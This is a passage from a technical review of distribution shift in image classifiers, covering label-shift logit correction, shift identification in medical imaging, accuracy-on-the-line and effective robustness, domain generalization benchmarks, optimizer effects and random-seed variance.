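If the test images have the same long tail as the training images, there is class imbalance but no distribution shift. Overall accuracy can then be misleading. If 99% of the images are cats, a classifier that labels everything "cat" scores 99%.

The usual tests on CIFAR-10-LT involve a distribution shift, since the classes vary in size in the training set but are all the same size in the test set. This is a label shift, because researchers remove training images at random within each class, which leaves the appearance of each class unchanged.

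Hong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, show how much the class frequencies in a test set matter. They trained a network on a long-tailed version of ImageNet and tested it, with the same weights, on sets with different class frequencies. It scored 66.3% when the classes common in training were also common in the test set, 48.2% when the test set was balanced, and 27.9% when the classes rare in training were the common ones. In both unbalanced test sets, the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest.

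The network does badly on the reversed set partly because it has learned how common each class was in training. Before choosing a label, it gives each class y a score f_y, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y) / Σ_c exp(f_c)

Training pushes these probabilities towards p_train(y | x), the probability of each label in the training data. Write π_train(y) and π_test(y) for the frequency of class y in training and in testing. By Bayes' rule,

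p_train(y | x) = p(x | y) π_train(y) / p_train(x)

p_test(y | x) = p(x | y) π_test(y) / p_test(x)

The factor p(x | y) is the same in both lines, so dividing one by the other removes it:

p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x) × [π_test(y) / π_train(y)] × [p_train(x) / p_test(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class and cannot affect which class wins. Taking logarithms gives the corrected score:

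corrected f_y = f_y + log π_test(y) − log π_train(y)

Suppose 90% of the training images show cats and 10% show frogs, while the test set has equal numbers of each. The network gives a blurry photograph a 75% probability of being a cat and a 25% probability of being a frog. We can use the natural logarithms of these probabilities as the scores.

| | Cat | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | −0.29 | −1.39 |
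| Correction | log 0.5 − log 0.9 = −0.59 | log 0.5 − log 0.1 = +1.61 |
| Corrected score | −0.88 | +0.22 |
| Corrected probability | 25% | 75% |

The best guess changes from cat to frog. The photograph looked three times as typical of a frog as of a cat, but cat was the better guess in training because cats were nine times as common there.

The correction needs no retraining. Hong and colleagues tested it on the long-tailed ImageNet network. Accuracy barely changed when the class frequencies in the test set resembled those in training (from 66.3% to 66.6%), but it rose from 48.2% to 52.8% on the balanced test set and from 27.9% to 49.0% on the reversed one.

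The derivation makes two assumptions that may fail. The first is that each class looks the same in training and testing. If it doesn't, the formula needs a further factor, p_test(x | y) / p_train(x | y), which appears in *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* (2024) and cannot be calculated from class frequencies alone. The second is that the network's outputs equal p_train(y | x). *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this unattainable in practice, so the correction will usually be somewhat inaccurate even for a pure label shift.

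### Errors that the correction leaves

Changing the scores can remove errors caused by expecting the wrong class frequencies, but it cannot teach the network what a rare class looks like. Buda and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of error and mainly use a measure that the first does not affect, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For each class, the AUC is the probability that a random image of that class gets a higher score for that class than a random image of another class. Multiplying all the scores for a class by the same positive number does not change their order or, therefore, the AUC.

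The AUC still fell from about 99% to 90% when Buda and colleagues cut 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to a hundredth of the size of the others. The networks had therefore become worse at telling classes apart, in addition to having predictions skewed toward the class frequencies in the training data. Some of this drop may come from having less data, because the imbalanced set was only about a tenth the size of the original.

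In Hong and colleagues' results, accuracy on the two unbalanced test sets differed by 38.4 points before correction and by 17.6 points after it, when the network had the right class frequencies for both. The remaining gap is a rough estimate of the error that correction leaves. The most likely reason for it is that most images in the reversed set belong to classes the network had rarely seen, though some of those classes may simply be harder.

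Similarly, on CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed dataset with 100 classes, the correction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 61.2% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and from 41.0% to 45.3% at a ratio of 100. The accuracy gap between the two ratios shrank only from 18.0 points to 15.9. The set with the lower ratio also has about 1.8 times as many images, so the remaining gap again reflects both imbalance and the amount of data.

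Theory also predicts more errors on small classes. Cao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error for class j, which in simplified form is

error_j ≲ (1/γ_j) × √(C/n_j) + (log n)/√n_j

Here n_j is the number of training images in class j, n is the total number of training images, and C measures how complex the network is. The margin γ_j is the smallest difference, across the training images of class j, between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. If the margin stays the same, cutting a class from 5,000 images to 500 multiplies the first term by √10, or about 3.2. The bound may be loose, so the actual error need not grow that much.

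Class imbalance can also harm a network's features, which are the patterns that its earlier layers detect and pass to its final layer. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021), Liu, HaoChen and colleagues compared features learned from balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same total number of images. They then trained a new final layer on balanced data, which removes the preference for common classes. Features from the imbalanced sets still gave lower accuracy.

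Liu and colleagues suggest that a network trained with labels learns the features that separate the common classes and may miss those that identify a rare one. They prove this for a simplified case with two common classes and one rare class. The common classes differ in one direction, and the rare class stands out in another. Training with labels finds the first direction but fits the rare class mostly through random details of its few examples. Self-supervised training, which uses images without labels, finds both directions. In their experiments, class imbalance also reduced accuracy less with self-supervised features than with supervised ones.

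Showing rare images more often during training can lower accuracy. In *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Yuan (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, meaning the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, which has five. With random batches of 128, the smallest class is missing from about 94% of batches. When Yuan instead drew every class equally often, each of those five images appeared about 22 times per epoch, and accuracy fell for both common and rare classes. Yuan attributes the drop to overfitting.

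Buda and colleagues, by contrast, found no overfitting when they repeated rare images, and usually found that it helped. The difference may lie in how few images there were to repeat, since even at the highest ratio they tried on CIFAR-10, 50, the rare classes still had 100 images each. (How much accuracy better training settings can recover is the subject of a later section.)

### Stable but wrong predictions on retinal scans

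Label shift can be mistaken for a fault in the network. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six slight changes to each test image, such as a small rotation or a little noise, and scored the consistency of the network's predictions from 0 to 1. The score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how little the network's confidence changes. They then subtracted the average consistency from the accuracy. A large negative gap means many predictions are stable but wrong.

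The gap between accuracy and average consistency was small for most networks on ordinary photographs. It was much larger on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, where a ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 62.9% and an average consistency of 0.930, for a gap of −0.301.

One possible explanation for the gap was that the pretrained network was poorly matched to the scans. The ResNet-18 had learned its features from ImageNet photographs, and Kalita and Singh had trained only a new final layer on the scans. The features might be stable but not useful for telling retinal diseases apart. If so, adapting the network more thoroughly should remove the gap.

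Training the final layer for longer did not help. Fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights on the scans, reduced the gap to −0.156. A ResNet-18 trained only on the scans, with no ImageNet features, still had a gap of −0.206. When its training was stopped at the point where it matched the original network's accuracy, its gap was slightly larger than the original's (−0.331 against −0.308). A poor match between ImageNet features and the scans therefore cannot be the only cause.

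The class frequencies explained another part of the gap. In the training set, 47.2% of scans are normal and only 8.0% show drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, but the test set has equal numbers of all four classes. To correct for this difference, Kalita and Singh added log π_test − log π_train to each class's score, where π is the class's frequency. Averaged over their models, the gap shrank by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. The networks identified 53% of drusen scans, up from 14%. When Kalita and Singh estimated the test frequencies from the unlabelled test scans instead of using the known values, the gap shrank only to −0.224.

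They also produced the effect deliberately, which is stronger evidence that label shift can cause it. They removed 98% of the bird and cat images from CIFAR-10's training set and trained a new final layer. The gap widened from −0.060 to −0.175, and the classifier recognised only 9% of birds and cats, although its predictions for them remained fairly stable. Correcting the scores reduced the gap to −0.083, undoing about 80% of the increase.

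The OCTMNIST results also provide a real version of the two-by-two comparison of data and training introduced at the start with invented numbers. The validation scans have the same class frequencies as the training scans, so testing on them removes the label shift. For the ResNet-18, the gaps were:

| | Test scans (equal classes) | Validation scans (training frequencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final layer trained | −0.301 | −0.128 |
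| All weights fine-tuned | −0.156 | −0.021 |

Fine-tuning improves the gap by 0.145 on the test scans and 0.107 on the validation scans. Removing the label shift improves it by 0.173 without fine-tuning and 0.135 with it. The two effects are similar in size and interact only a little, though the comparison is imperfect because the two columns use different scans. The gap also depends largely on the error rate, since nearly every network in the study had a high consistency score, so it reflects stability less than its definition suggests.

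### Identifying the type of shift without labels

Kalita and Singh knew the class frequencies in their test set, but a hospital usually doesn't know them for new scans. If its classifier's predictions change, the cause could be a change in the patients or in the scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that tries to identify which has happened without labels for the new images.

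It compares the new images with a reference set using the classifier's output probabilities and features from a separate self-supervised network. These features can reflect aspects of an image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the outputs were better for detecting prevalence shift (label shift) and the features were better for detecting covariate shift. On chest X-rays, for example, the outputs revealed fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women.

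If either signal differs significantly, the method continues as follows:

1. It estimates the class frequencies of the new images from the classifier's outputs.
2. It resamples the reference set to have the same frequencies.
3. It compares the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, it reports a prevalence shift.
4. If the features still differ, there is a covariate shift. The method reports a mixture if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, and a covariate shift alone otherwise.

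Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created the shifts by changing the proportions of diseased patients, women, scanners or source datasets in sets of real images. With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of covariate shifts caused by changes in how the images were acquired. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixtures. Results for mixtures ranged from about 75% on one chest X-ray dataset to 100% on the retinal photographs.

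Identifying the type of shift matters because correcting for the wrong one can make predictions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier. The classifier gives higher pneumonia scores, so software designed to correct for prevalence shift estimates that 30% of patients now have the disease. It then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by (0.3/0.1)/(0.7/0.9), or about 3.9. This raises a patient's predicted probability from 20% to 49%, although the disease is no more common than before and the scores were already too high. If the prevalence has changed but the scanner has not, adjusting the images to look as if they came from a different scanner does not correct for the change. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that such mistakes are harmful but do not measure the harm.

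Their formal definition of prevalence shift is also unusual because it holds p(y | x) fixed. If p(y | x) were fixed, the classifier's probabilities would need no correction. But their method resamples whole classes, which makes sense only if p(x | y) is fixed, as in the usual definition.

A method of this kind would also fail to detect class imbalance without a shift. If drusen are equally rare in the training, reference and new images, neither signal should differ, even if the classifier misses most cases of drusen.

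### Imbalance in backgrounds and other attributes

A training set can have equal classes and still be unbalanced in other ways. For example, a set of 5,000 cat photographs and 5,000 dog photographs might include only 100 of each taken indoors. The correction adds zero to both scores because the class frequencies match those of a balanced test set, but the network was trained on very few indoor photographs of either animal.

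Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate these cases by describing an image x as a combination of core features, which identify the class, and attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x) = [p(core | y) / p(core)] × [p(a | y, core) / p(a | core)] × p(y)

Class imbalance changes p(y), while attribute imbalance affects the middle factor. Yang and colleagues distinguished four types of problem and tested whether rebalancing the training data helped with each. They split each network into its final layer and the feature-producing layers before it, and rebalanced the training of each part separately. The table gives the change in accuracy on the worst-performing group compared with ordinary training. The examples are invented.

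| Problem | Example | Final layer rebalanced | Features rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Few dogs | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | Most cats indoors, most dogs outdoors | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few indoor photographs of either animal | +0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalization | No indoor photographs at all | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the final layer helped greatly with class imbalance but not with attribute imbalance. This fits the idea that much of the harm from class imbalance is a bias toward common classes, which a new final layer can remove. Rebalancing the features did not help with class imbalance. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that imbalance harms features, because sampling the same few images more often may not repair that harm.

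These averages are only a rough guide to image classifiers. Some of the 12 datasets contain text, and many have several problems at once, so Yang and colleagues assigned each dataset to its dominant type.

They also found that the rule for choosing which saved version of a network to keep can greatly affect accuracy on the worst group. Developers often save a network at many points during training and keep the version with the highest validation accuracy. On average over six datasets, the version chosen this way was 15.0 points less accurate on the worst group than the best version available. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class reduced the gap to 1.8 points and required no information about backgrounds or other attributes.

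## Do training settings affect accuracy on shifted data beyond their effect on ordinary accuracy?

In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy tend to rise together, so a setting that raises OOD accuracy may help with the shift specifically or just make the network more accurate in general. To tell which, researchers train many networks with different settings and plot each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

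### Thousands of models near one line

The best-known plots of this kind come from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. Each point in a plot is one model. All the models in a plot learned from the same kind of data but differed in architecture, training configuration, number of training images and random seed.

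Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes must eventually stop or bend. Miller and colleagues avoid this by rescaling both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. For an accuracy a, Φ⁻¹(a) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share a of the curve's area to its left. Accuracies of 50%, 84%, 97.7% and 99.9% become roughly 0, 1, 2 and 3. Going from 97.7% to 99.9% thus counts as much as going from 84% to 97.7%. On these axes many of the plots follow

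Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog from CIFAR-10-C | 790 | 0.990 |
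| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

Miller and colleagues ran three experiments on training settings with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. In one they varied model size, regularization (such as weight decay) and optimizer settings. In another they tested each network after every epoch, and in the third they trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. The line relating accuracy on the two test sets had an R² of 0.99 each time. Networks with poor settings, too little training or too few images lost accuracy on both test sets but stayed on the same line. The same happened with CINIC-10, fog and the satellite images.

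For shifts like these, ID and OOD scores do little to identify the cause of a failure, because a network that stopped training too early and one trained on too few images can end up at the same point on the line.

An R² of 0.99 is still compatible with small effects, because the models in these experiments range from very poor to very good. If their rescaled OOD scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, about the distance from 60% to 80% accuracy, a typical model lies 0.06 from the line, or about 1.7 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Miller and colleagues conjecture that the line is accurate to within one percentage point for some shifts, including CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (another new test set).

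They also offer a simple mathematical model of why the line might exist. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the images of each class follow a bell curve in d dimensions with average yμ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ labels an image x by the sign of θ·x, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to γσ. Putting the new values into the formula gives

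Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + βθ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is usually about 1/√d in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 1/√d is about 0.02. Ignoring this term leaves a line whose slope depends only on the shift, and training determines how far along that line a classifier falls.

The argument holds only if θ is independent of Δ. If the training data contain information about the shift, the classifier can end up above the line. Classifiers can also stray from the line if the shift changes the shape of the bell curve as well as its width. Miller and colleagues tested the second prediction on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise, which treats every pixel independently, and 0.93 with noise that varied across pixels in the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 images.

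### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, it gives a baseline for judging a network. Effective robustness, which Taori and others formalised in 2020, is the OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset)

Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the offset is −0.3 (both invented). For a network with 80% ID accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, so the line gives 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.3 = 0.46. The predicted accuracy on shifted data is then Φ(0.46), or about 68%.

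| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Network B | 95% | 68% | 88% | −20 points |
| Network C | 95% | 88% | 88% | 0 |

A and B have the same OOD accuracy but different problems. A is weak in general, and anything that raises its ID accuracy to 95% should raise its OOD accuracy to about 88%. B already has high ID accuracy, so its developers should look for something that makes it unusually sensitive to the shift. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy would be misleading here, because it is 12 points for A and only 7 for C, although neither is more sensitive to the shift than the line predicts.

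A network can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a network's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line. If network C guesses at random among ten classes half the time, it scores 52.5% on ordinary images and about 49% on shifted ones. The line predicts about 40% on shifted images, so the network has an effective robustness of +9 points even though guessing made it less accurate. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both accuracies alongside effective robustness.

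Effective robustness also depends on which models define the line. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed one trend (R² = 0.881) and networks trained from scratch followed another, much looser one (R² = 0.536). If a second group of reference models in the example had an offset of 0, their line would predict 78% for network A, and network A's effective robustness would fall from 0 to −10 points without any change to the network. A developer should therefore choose reference models that had access to similar data. This is difficult for networks trained on huge web collections, which may already include the kinds of images in the shifted test set, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

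Effective robustness means little when ID and OOD accuracy don't follow a linear trend. The clearest case is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Among networks with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong augmentation reduced it considerably, so on this dataset at least one training setting affects OOD accuracy in a way that can't be predicted from ID accuracy. Weight decay may be another such setting, since it seemed to change the trend on iWildCam for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

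### Ordinary training against methods built for shift

If training settings only moved networks along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, getting above that line might take special training methods. The field of domain generalization develops such methods. A network trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then must classify images from a domain it has not seen, such as sketches.

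Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that uneven tuning accounted for some of the reported progress. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, and compared eight methods designed for shift with ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all the training images. They gave each method the same budget of 20 random combinations of settings for each hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

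ERM averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, the best of the special methods, and 65.5% for the worst. Tuned ERM also beat the best earlier published results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, along with more training data in one case. They do not separate these factors and note that the other methods might improve with the same treatment. A later version of DomainBed covers 14 methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives a similar account of DomainBed's main lesson, that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

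The settings themselves came from three different selection rules, each of which used different validation images:

| How the settings were chosen | ERM, all seven datasets | ERM without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Images from the hidden test domain | 68.9% | 70.7% |

The right-hand column, calculated from their results, leaves out Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. This artificial dataset causes most of the gap between the first two rules. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say, choosing settings with images from the test domain is a kind of cheating, but it is informative. On Terra Incognita, another set of wildlife photographs, it raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%.

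This is fairly direct evidence that settings can affect OOD accuracy beyond their effect on ID accuracy. The training-domain rule picks the network with the highest ID validation accuracy, so any other network from the same 20 should have no higher ID accuracy, apart from chance. Yet the network picked by the test-domain rule had OOD accuracy over five points higher. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the test-domain rule considered only the final version of each network, with no early stopping.

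*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's protocol does not address pretrained weights, which can carry information about the supposedly unseen domain. Most DomainBed networks start from weights trained on ImageNet.

### Optimizers and learning rates

DomainBed tuned the settings of one optimizer, Adam. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared five. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Momentum SGD also carries over part of the previous update, and Nesterov momentum is a variant of it. Adam and RMSprop are adaptive, which means that they adjust the step size separately for each weight. In simplified form, Adam's step is

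step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of recent slopes, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant.

Naganuma and colleagues used the seven DomainBed datasets, two text datasets from the WILDS collection and the Backgrounds Challenge, in which each object appears in front of a background from another photograph. They used an automatic search to tune learning rate, weight decay and other settings for the best ID validation accuracy. The search ran between 200 and 1,160 trials for each optimizer on each dataset, producing more than 20,000 models. Training on the Backgrounds Challenge took 256 GPU-hours per network, so they compared only momentum SGD (347 trials) and Adam (567) on that dataset.

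They then compared networks with similar ID accuracy. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of OOD accuracy across networks in the highest band of ID accuracy.

| | Momentum SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 78.6% ± 6.1 | 70.9% ± 7.0 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 75.0% ± 4.7 | 69.1% ± 5.6 |
| Office-Home (household objects in four styles) | 60.4% ± 2.4 | 57.7% ± 3.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.2% ± 8.3 | 40.8% ± 8.1 |
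| Rotated MNIST (rotated digits) | 87.8% ± 5.3 | 94.4% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments (text) | 44.8% ± 6.6 | 23.6% ± 7.4 |

Momentum SGD did better on most of the datasets, with by far the largest gap on text. When Naganuma and colleagues instead compared the ten best models for each optimizer, selected using validation images from the training domains, a non-adaptive optimizer came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the Backgrounds Challenge, the best single network trained with momentum SGD scored 80.09%, and the best trained with Adam scored 77.90%.

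The bands of ID accuracy are ten points wide, so networks in the same band may not be equally good on ordinary images. A separate comparison on PACS matched ID accuracy more closely. Networks trained with momentum SGD and Adam had ID accuracies of 96.79% and 96.78%, but OOD accuracies of 87.03% and 83.94%. We would expect such a gap if the optimizer affected robustness to the shift, but it is not decisive because Adam's accuracy on PACS also varied by about six points with the random seed (see the next section).

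The advantage was small or absent elsewhere. With a vision transformer on PACS, the two optimizers scored 90.28% and 90.05%. On CIFAR-10-C they scored 42.9% and 42.1%, with standard deviations of almost seven points. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that settings matter little for some changes to CIFAR-10, though accuracy under Gaussian noise did not have a linear relationship with ordinary accuracy.

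Adam's lower OOD accuracy may also be due partly to the choice of ε. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam's step is close to the learning rate times m/ε, which is momentum SGD with a different learning rate. Naganuma and colleagues capped ε at 0.001 to keep Adam adaptive, but in an additional experiment, larger values brought its OOD accuracy closer to that of momentum SGD. A developer could therefore attribute the failure to the optimizer or to ε, depending on which settings they are willing to change.

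The learning rate may matter too. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images with a spurious correlation, an easy clue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. In one dataset, each CIFAR-10 class appears with its own type of corruption in all but 10% of the training images. A network can do well in training by recognising the corruption and ignoring the object.

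Across several datasets, architectures and optimizers, higher learning rates made networks rely more on the object and less on the easy clue. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes on the few images where the clue suggests the wrong label. These mistakes produce a large loss, which presumably pushes the network to learn something other than the clue. They also present evidence that large learning rates help on ordinary datasets partly because those datasets contain hidden spurious correlations. If so, a large learning rate could improve ID and OOD accuracy for the same reason, and the network would move up the line on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy.

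### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

In some experiments, models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong labels in the training set can cause this.

In a simple example, a linear classifier adds up weighted features of an image. A few signal features determine the correct label, and many nuisance features, such as the exact shade of a patch of background, are unrelated to it. If some training labels are wrong, the classifier cannot fit them using the signal features, so to reach 100% training accuracy it has to memorise the mislabelled images by putting weight on nuisance features. These weights are small and may do little harm on ordinary test images. But if a shift changes many nuisance features at once in directions that favour the wrong label, the small effects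 add up.

For example, suppose an image has a score of +2, where any positive score is correct. The classifier uses 100 nuisance features with a weight of 0.05 each, and the shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, to −0.5, so the classifier gets the image wrong. With only 20 nuisance features, the score would fall by 0.5, to +1.5, and the answer would still be correct.

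Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. Under certain conditions, the shift makes the classifier get a previously positive image wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here n is the number of nuisance features in use, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. γ is the average harmful movement, σ measures how much the shift varies at random, and C is the highest score of any image before the shift. In the example, with C = 2 and σ = 0.5, Γ is 2 and the probability is at least 86%.

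More training data can make this worse. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the classifier to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, the classifier used more nuisance features as the training set grew, but its ID accuracy still rose because it also learned the signal better. Plotting shifted accuracy against ID accuracy for classifiers trained on different amounts of data then gives a downward slope.

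They found a similar pattern in satellite photographs where the region was a spurious clue to the label. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks with various learning rates, weight decays and sizes. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relationship was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size.

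The harm here comes from wrong labels and continued training together. Wrong labels alone did not reverse the slope, and neither did training to 100% accuracy on correct labels. A developer could reasonably blame either cause, and correcting either might help.

Memorising noisy labels does not always lower OOD accuracy. In Naganuma and colleagues' Colored MNIST experiments, the best Adam network reached 73.9% on the test domain and the best momentum SGD network only 34.2%, apparently because the Adam network memorised training images instead of learning the colour rule. The test domain reverses the relationship between colour and label, so a network that follows colour gets only about 10% right and almost any other behaviour scores higher. Adam's advantage disappeared when Naganuma and colleagues chose models in the usual way, by validation accuracy on the training domains, and both optimizers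 scored about 10%.

Models with higher ID accuracy can do worse on some groups of OOD images even when they do better on OOD images overall. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the OOD images for subsets with the most negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 for all the images but −0.60 for a subset containing 77% of them. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. In PACS, such subsets contained only around 6% of the images.

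A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models they had not used to select it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. Wrong test labels might still contribute, since a better network is more likely to recognise what a mislabelled image shows and be marked wrong for it.

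Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that many popular benchmarks show an upward line because their shifts do not include harmful changes in spurious correlations. On this view, the line reflects researchers' choice of test sets more than it reflects shifts in general. That seems a fair criticism of any claim that the line is universal, but the original result doesn't depend on that claim, since Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions themselves. The relationship can also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped pattern under spurious correlation, and Naganuma and colleagues found that OOD accuracy rose at an increasing rate with ID accuracy on PACS but levelled off on CivilComments.

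### Augmentation as a setting and as data

Augmentation is the training setting with the most obvious connection to shift. If the test images are foggy, adding artificial fog to the training images is a natural remedy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal" because the more a developer varies a property of the training images, the less the network can rely on it. If that property happens to be one that changes between domains, OOD accuracy should improve.

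The benefit therefore depends on how well the augmentation matches the shift. Changing colours at random may help with tissue images from hospitals that use different stains. ImageNet-V2 is harder to imitate because no simple transformation accounts for the difference between its photographs and the originals, and Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation and other robustness methods did not raise accuracy above the usual line there. Even for corruptions, an augmentation may help with only some types. Patch Gaussian, the noise augmentation discussed earlier, lost most of its advantage on a different set of corruptions.

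Augmentation also blurs the distinction between a data fault and a training fault. Suppose a developer adds fog to each training image with probability q. The network then learns from the distribution

p_new(x) = (1 − q) × p(x) + q × p_fog(x)

where p(x) describes the original images and p_fog(x) their foggy versions. Adding a folder of the same foggy images to the training set, in the right proportion, would produce the same distribution. If the original network fails in fog, one developer can say that the training set lacked foggy images and another can say that q was wrongly set to zero. Both describe the same failure, and retraining with fog would support both equally well.

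Which description is more useful depends on what the developer can change. A fog setting counts as a training fault only if fog is among the permitted settings, because room for improvement depends on which values are permitted. DomainBed's rules explicitly allow random crops and colour changes on natural photographs but forbid rotating the training images of Rotated MNIST, because the researchers already know that rotation is the shift.

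If a classifier is trained with artificial fog, testing it on photographs of real fog can sometimes show whether this change of setting was enough to fix its errors. If the errors remain, the artificial fog was probably a poor substitute, and the developer may have to collect foggy photographs to train on.

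## How much can accuracy on shifted data vary when only the random seed changes?

Training the same architecture twice on the same images with the same settings will usually produce two different networks if the random seed changes. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the images, and the random choices made during augmentation, such as which photographs to flip.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 thousands of times, with a separate seed for each of these three sources. In short runs of 4 epochs, varying only the starting weights produced a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when all three varied. After 64 epochs the two figures were almost equal, at 0.158 and 0.160, and varying any one source was enough to produce the full variation.

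Slightly changing one starting weight has nearly the same effect as changing the seed. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks gave different labels to 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

### Underspecification

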